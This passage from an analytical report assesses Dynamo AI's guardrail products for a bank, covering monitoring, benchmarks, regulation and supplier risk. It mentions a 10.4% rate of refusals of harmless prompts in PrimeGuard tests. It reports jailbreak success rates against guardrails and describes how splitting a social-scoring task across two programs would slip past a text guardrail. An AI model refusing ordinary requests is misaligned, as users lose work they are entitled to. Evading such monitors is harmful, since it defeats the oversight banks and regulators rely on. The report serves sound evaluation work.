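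Dynamo AI's *How to Monitor Guardrails* therefore suggests also sampling the messages the guardrail was least certain about. This should turn up more missed violations, but staff can't estimate recall from this sample alone because it contains too many hard cases. The company also suggests automatic alarms, such as one that goes off when violations rise by 20% in an hour. At the example's rate of about 100 flags an hour, chance alone would set off this alarm roughly every two days, so the bank would need to adjust it to its own traffic.

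How staff fix a mistake depends on what caused it. If the guardrail misses insurance advice because the policy never mentions insurance, they add a behaviour and generate new examples. If it misses advice in an informal tone, the policy is fine but the training data needs more informal examples. Both fixes require retraining the model. The bank should then rerun its benchmark, because the old threshold may no longer give the same error rates. Dynamo AI estimates that monitoring and improving five guardrails takes five to nine hours a week. In that time, staff could read samples of the flags in the example, but nowhere near all of them.

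### How well DynamoGuard detects violations

When Dynamo AI launched DynamoGuard on 10 January 2024, Lin (2024) announced in *DynamoGuard* a "2-3X improvement" over "leading LLMs" in detecting violations, specifically prompt injections. Lin did not name the models or the test set and gave no detection rates, so a bank can't use the claim to assess the product. Lin also reported that LlamaGuard, a guardrail model from Meta, missed 86% of the attacks in two prompt-injection datasets. If LlamaGuard was the baseline, an improvement of two to three times would mean that DynamoGuard caught only 28% to 42%.

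That May, the company published a much better documented test of harmful-content detection. In a second post, *DynamoGuard*, Lin (2024) used 500 prompts, half safe and half unsafe, which people had labelled by blind majority vote. About 300 came from WildChat, a collection of real users' prompts. Lin reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. DynamoGuard scored 90.36 out of 100, 2.33 points more than the closest competitor, LlamaGuard-2. On 500 prompts, that is a difference of about a dozen answers and could be due to chance.

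A faster version of DynamoGuard took 0.0074 seconds per prompt instead of 0.26 and had an F1 score of 82.79. Lin wrote that it still beat all other providers in accuracy, the share of prompts classified correctly, but the F1 scores show that it did not beat LlamaGuard-2. When half the prompts are unsafe, an F1 score of 82.79 means an accuracy of at most 85%, while LlamaGuard-2's score of about 88 means an accuracy of at least 86%.

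Dynamo AI also sells ready-made policies called Foundation Guardrails. *Inside Foundation Guardrails* (Ahlawat, 2025) reports an average F1 of 0.94 on the company's own benchmarks, with false positive rates under 10%. F1 could be much lower in use, because it depends on how common violations are. A guardrail with 93% recall and a 5% false positive rate scores 0.94 if half the test messages are violations. On the bank's illustrative day, when violations are much rarer, the same guardrail would wrongly flag 4,975 replies, with a precision of 8.5% and an F1 of 0.16. So a guardrail can meet Dynamo AI's standard for release and still need a much higher threshold at the bank.

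No public independent test appears to include DynamoGuard. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes GuardBench as the first third-party ranking of guardrail models and reports that IBM's own models took six of the top ten places. But GuardBench ranks models on harmful content, so even a high rank would be weak evidence that a guardrail can recognize investment advice.

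### Guardrails without a trained classifier for each policy

Dynamo AI's researchers tried a different design in *PrimeGuard* (Manczak, Zemour and colleagues, 2024), running two copies of the same language model with different instructions and no extra training. The guard copy checks the user's message against the rules, classifies answering it as no violation, a potential violation or a direct violation, and writes a tip on how to respond. The main copy gives a helpful answer if the guard copy finds no violation, and politely refuses if it finds a direct one. For a potential violation, the guard copy reassesses the message and writes the reply itself.

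The researchers tested PrimeGuard on safe-eval, a set of 1,741 unsafe prompts they compiled from synthetic prompts and five existing collections. On Mixtral-8x22B, the largest model they tried, the share of safe responses rose from 60.8% to 97.0%. Average helpfulness on ordinary prompts rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.29 out of 5, and the success rate of an automated jailbreak method fell from 100% to 8%. However, the model that scored 60.8% did not have the safety rules in its instructions, so some of the improvement probably came from supplying them. Results were worse on smaller models. On Mistral-7B, the jailbreak method still succeeded 38% of the time, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 10.4%.

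PrimeGuard does not seem to be part of DynamoGuard. Mańczak (2024) presented it as research in *Dynamo AI Research Introduces PrimeGuard, a New Method for Improving the Safety*, with public code and a temporary demonstration, whereas DynamoGuard's documentation describes small trained models. PrimeGuard's results are therefore not evidence of how well DynamoGuard works.

DynaGuard, a guardrail model from the University of Maryland and Capital One that is unrelated to Dynamo AI, reads a user's written policy each time it checks a conversation. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) describe training it on conversations covering 40,000 policies so that it could apply rules it had never seen. A bank could then change its definition of investment advice by editing the policy, without generating new examples or retraining the model. Melissa Kazemi Rad of Capital One said in UMIACS's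 *UMD and Capital One Team Reinvent AI Guardrails* that financial institutions need guardrails that work across many applications "without requiring constant intervention or fine-tuning".

The researchers tested DynaGuard on 543 handcrafted conversations whose policies contained a median of ten rules, none of which had appeared in training. The 8-billion-parameter version did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. LlamaGuard3, a later version of Meta's model, had an F1 of only 13.1%, which suggests that guardrails built for general harms can do very badly on a company's own rules. DynaGuard's developers ran these tests themselves and did not include DynamoGuard. A small classifier trained on one policy may still be cheaper to run and more accurate on that policy. Anyone can download DynaGuard, so the bank could compare the two on the same labelled replies.

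## Judging the products against a bank's obligations

By this stage the bank has test reports, a tuned guardrail and a growing log of flagged replies. How much these matter to its supervisors depends partly on where it does business. The EU has a binding law with large fines, while supervisors in the US and Hong Kong rely more on guidance. The main US guidance on model risk does not cover assistants like this one.

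### What supervisors expect

From 2011, American banks managed their models under guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance, so a supplier that still advertises help with the 2011 version is referring to a withdrawn document. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

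Supervisors can still question the bank about its assistant. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative and agentic systems remain subject to the general risk management and governance expectations for banks. These are much less specific, so the bank has to decide how many attacks to try and what share of violations its guardrail should catch, and be ready to defend those choices. In April the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, so firmer expectations may follow.

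The new guidance may cover the guardrail but not the assistant. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. DynamoGuard's classifier seems to fit this definition because it takes in a reply and returns a score. A supervisor could object that the classifier is only part of a generative AI system. The bank loses little by treating the guardrail as covered, because the guidance is largely about validation and monitoring, which a classifier needs anyway.

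The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's de facto central bank, has dealt with generative AI more directly. In August 2024 it issued non-binding guidelines for customer-facing systems. Under these guidelines, banks should avoid disadvantaging particular groups and let customers opt out, and boards and senior managers "remain accountable for all the GenAI-driven decisions and processes" (Shen, *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines banks avoid bias against consumers*). Raymond Chan, HKMA's head of enforcement, said at a 2026 forum that if HKMA finds problems with a bank's internal controls, it will never accept the excuse that the machine caused them (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026). In October 2026 HKMA added a framework called ART, for accountability, resilience and trust, whose aims include clear responsibilities and effective human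 oversight (卢, *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*, 2026).

HKMA has also run a sandbox, a controlled setting in which banks try out generative AI with feedback from their supervisor. HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes the first round, which had 15 projects from 10 banks. It lists separate classifiers that guard against prompt injection by blocking malicious prompts before they reach the main model, and scanners that guard against leaks by redacting account numbers and personal identifiers before delivery. It also lists human review of low-confidence answers, and audit trails that link each answer to its source. DynamoGuard is built to do the first two jobs and can help with the others. But the report describes what banks tried rather than what HKMA requires, so adopting all of these measures wouldn't by itself make a bank compliant.

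The second round had 27 projects from 20 banks, and HKMA (2025) described "A.I. vs. A.I.", in which one AI system checks another's output, as a defining theme. More than 60% of the projects explored agents. In August 2026 Hang Seng Bank joined a later version of the sandbox to test an "AI reviewer" that checks a chatbot's replies before customers receive them, according to 信報財經新聞's *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*. A DynamoGuard guardrail on replies does the same job, so Hang Seng's project supports the general design, though not Dynamo AI's version of it. HKMA's *Second cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* lists Dyna.AI, a different company with a similar name, among the technology partners, but not Dynamo AI.

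### What the products can supply

Test reports fit a bank's obligations most easily. A bank that has to manage its assistant's risks must be able to show that it looked for them, and a DynamoEval report records what the software tried and what happened. The written policies are also useful, perhaps more than the company suggests in its marketing, because the bank's lawyers have to write down in advance what the assistant may and may not do.

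Logs matter most after something has gone wrong. Suppose a customer complains in November about investment advice the assistant gave in March. If the log contains the reply, the guardrail's score, the threshold and the policy version in force that day, staff can work out whether the guardrail missed a violation or the policy allowed the advice. Dynamo AI tells public-sector buyers that its software records every policy decision and, for agents, tracks policy versions and approvals. The bank should check that its own installation keeps the full text of replies that passed, because a log of only flagged replies would omit the March advice.

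Keeping every reply creates a new store of customers' financial details, which is a risk. Banks in HKMA's sandbox restricted access to sensitive data by role and limited how long they kept it. The bank here, not a supplier, has to choose a retention period long enough for complaints to arrive and short enough to defend to a privacy regulator.

The log should also record which document each answer came from. If the assistant quotes the wrong penalty for closing a deposit early, staff need to know whether it misstated the current terms or accurately repeated an old version. Several banks in the sandbox had their chatbots cite the document and paragraph for this reason. A guardrail's check of the reply wouldn't show which error had occurred.

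A bank can buy only part of what human review requires. One bank in the sandbox used a model to decide whether information about a possible match referred to the same customer. The model's "not sure" answers had low precision because the training data contained too few ambiguous cases. The bank set an uncertainty threshold, sent doubtful cases to compliance experts, and used their decisions to improve the model. DynamoGuard offers a similar loop of flags, corrections and retraining. The bank still has to provide the experts' time and give them the authority to overrule the software or switch the assistant off.

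Guardrails are badly suited to catching unfair treatment, because it can be visible only when replies are compared. An assistant might describe three savings accounts to a customer of 30 but only one to a customer of 70 with the same needs. If both replies are accurate and polite, a guardrail that checks them one at a time cannot detect the difference. A bank in HKMA's sandbox tested its chatbot for such differences with pairs of questions that were identical except for one attribute, such as age or gender. It replaced any mention of the attribute in the answers with a placeholder, then compared their wording, clarity and tone across more than 500 results. Banks have to make these comparisons in testing, with questions they write for their own products.

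Independent validation has to come from outside the team that built the system, so Dynamo AI can't provide it for a guardrail it sold. Banks in the sandbox typically kept about a tenth of their data out of training and used it only for the final evaluation. A bank buying DynamoGuard can do the same with real replies that neither its policy writers nor Dynamo AI has seen. The new US guidance also discusses validating outside suppliers' products, and a bank that already does this for its credit models has staff who know how.

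### The guardrails for Article 5

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, has applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of global revenue, according to *Foundation Guardrails for the EU AI Act* (Ahlawat, 2025). Five days before the article took effect, Dynamo AI launched a set of ready-made guardrails for it. Ahlawat lists five areas they cover: manipulation, social scoring, criminal risk assessment, biometric categorization and emotion recognition. The guardrails are for text-based systems, according to a Dynamo AI press release. Those for manipulation and emotion recognition check only outputs, and the others check both inputs and outputs.

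A single message can be enough to reveal social scoring. If a loan officer asks an internal assistant to rate an applicant's character from years of social media posts, and to reject the applicant if the rating is low, the request contains nearly everything that makes the practice unlawful. But a bank could also split the task between two programs. One could send the posts to a model and ask for a "reliability" score from 1 to 10, and the other could reject applicants who score below 4. The guardrail would receive the posts, a vague request and a score, but not the rule for rejecting applicants.

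The guardrail for criminal risk assessment is more likely to cause trouble by flagging lawful questions. Article 5 bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but not AI that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Banks have to report suspected money laundering, and one bank in HKMA's sandbox fine-tuned a model to draft the reports. An investigator can lawfully ask whether 14 transfers just below a reporting limit suggest laundering, but the question looks a lot like a forbidden one. A bank should add such questions to the allowed behaviours before switching this guardrail on for its investigators.

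Whether a message is manipulative depends on facts outside its text. Under the Act, a technique counts as manipulation only if it distorts people's decisions and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A classifier can learn to recognize pressure, as in "This rate ends tonight, so sign now," but it can't check whether the rate ends tonight or what happened to the customers who signed.

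A text guardrail is least suited to the two biometric areas. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and Article 5 bans it only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. An assistant that writes "the customer seems angry" after reading an email is not doing this. A call-centre system that scores employees' moods from their voices may well be, and its scores can go straight to a manager's screen without passing through DynamoGuard. This particular ban would not apply if the bank used the system only on customers' voices, although the software and its output could be identical. Similarly, a guardrail could catch a typed request for biometric categorization, such as guessing someone's religion from a photograph, but not a program that sorts the photographs without a typed request.

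The five areas also omit parts of Article 5. The omitted bans on collecting faces from the internet to build a recognition database and on live facial recognition by the police matter little to most banks, but the ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation matters more. A bank that aimed expensive loans at people already in serious debt could send them ordinary advertisements. The choice of recipients and the harm to them would make the practice unlawful, and the wording might not reveal either.

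The guardrails can't determine whether a bank complies. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that some prohibitions can apply regardless of what the company intended or knew. The law firm advises assessing what a system can do and how people are likely to use it, then choosing safeguards, which may include technical guardrails. A bank would therefore start by listing all its AI systems, including those that don't generate text. The guardrails seem most useful after that, on a general assistant for employees. The bank can't foresee every request employees will make, and a loan officer might well try social scoring without knowing that it is illegal.

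Dynamo AI tells buyers of its ready-made guardrails to "stay confident that you're secure against emerging regulations, like the EU AI Act". That claim is too strong. A competitor, CalypsoAI, describes a similar package more accurately in *EU AI Act Compliance Just Got Easier* (2025), as "baseline coverage" and a first step for firms that have done nothing yet.

### Customers, partners and resellers

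A bank would like to know how the products have worked at other banks, but little public information is available. The endorsements in the table come from Dynamo AI's home page, and the date of the Itochu partnership comes from the company's *Resources*.

| Organization | Role | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experian | User | Undated endorsement from a vice president of engineering |
| US Army | Customer | Research contract, which Dynamo AI announced on 12 December 2025 |
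| Lenovo | Business partner | Undated endorsement from an executive in its commercial products business |
| Intel | Hardware partner | Undated endorsement from a vice president, and Intel's 2026 page on guardrails that run on a device |
| Itochu Techno-Solutions | Partner for financial institutions | Partnership, which Dynamo AI announced on 29 April 2025 |
| Carahsoft | Reseller to the public sector | Product pages, and a list of company news from 2025 |

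None of these organizations is a bank. Experian, a credit-reporting company, comes closest, and its endorsement mentions rapid deployment and better offerings for clients but no error rates or savings. Lenovo's endorsement describes what it and Dynamo AI do together for other businesses, so it reads as a partner's statement rather than a user's. Another endorsement on the page names a product manager but no employer. The only measurements from any of these organizations are Intel's limits on delay, which are unrelated to accuracy.

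Dynamo AI has also referred to deployments with Fortune-ranked companies, but without names, buyers can't check the claim. Banks often prefer not to reveal their security suppliers, so the lack of named banks is only weak evidence that no banks use the products. Still, because no banks are named, a buyer should ask to speak privately to one that runs DynamoGuard on live customer traffic and find out how often the guardrail is wrong.

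The Army contract is a better sign of demand than of performance. Dynamo AI describes it as a "Direct to Phase II" award, which skips the usual feasibility stage, and promises the Army a finished toolkit at the end. The company's public-sector page also lists "IL2-IL6 Ready", referring to the US defence department's security levels for cloud data. "Ready" is the company's word and doesn't mean that the department has authorized the product at those levels. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, on the same list, are more relevant to a bank because they concern how a supplier protects information, though neither is a test of whether a guardrail recognizes investment advice.

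### Whether a small supplier will last

Dynamo AI is still small and independent, but larger companies have been buying similar firms. OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems. Harvey, a legal AI company, bought Guardrails AI that September, and the security company F5 now owns CalypsoAI. A new owner can bring money and staff, but it can also raise prices, merge the product into its own, or lose interest in customers outside its market. A bank has no particular reason to expect Harvey, for example, to keep building for banks.

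The Promptfoo deal is also the best argument for Dynamo AI staying independent. A bank that rents models from OpenAI and two of its competitors may not want one of those companies to own the software that compares their models. Dynamo AI doesn't sell a general-purpose model, so it has less reason to favour one. But it sells both the tests and the guardrails, so it still has an interest in the results.

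If Dynamo AI closed or changed hands, guardrails on the bank's own servers could keep running for as long as the licence allowed, but some would go out of date sooner than others. A guardrail on investment advice might work for a year or more without retraining, because the definition of investment advice changes slowly. One that blocks jailbreaks would need retraining much sooner, because attackers keep inventing new methods.

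The bank can prepare for this in its contract, which should give it the right to export its policies, corrected training examples and logs in a form other software can read. The contract should also require notice of any change of ownership and let the bank keep using the installed version for a set period. The corrected examples are probably the most valuable to export because they contain the lawyers' decisions on borderline cases. The bank could use them to train a replacement classifier or to test a model such as DynaGuard. Exporting one policy during the pilot would show whether the process works.
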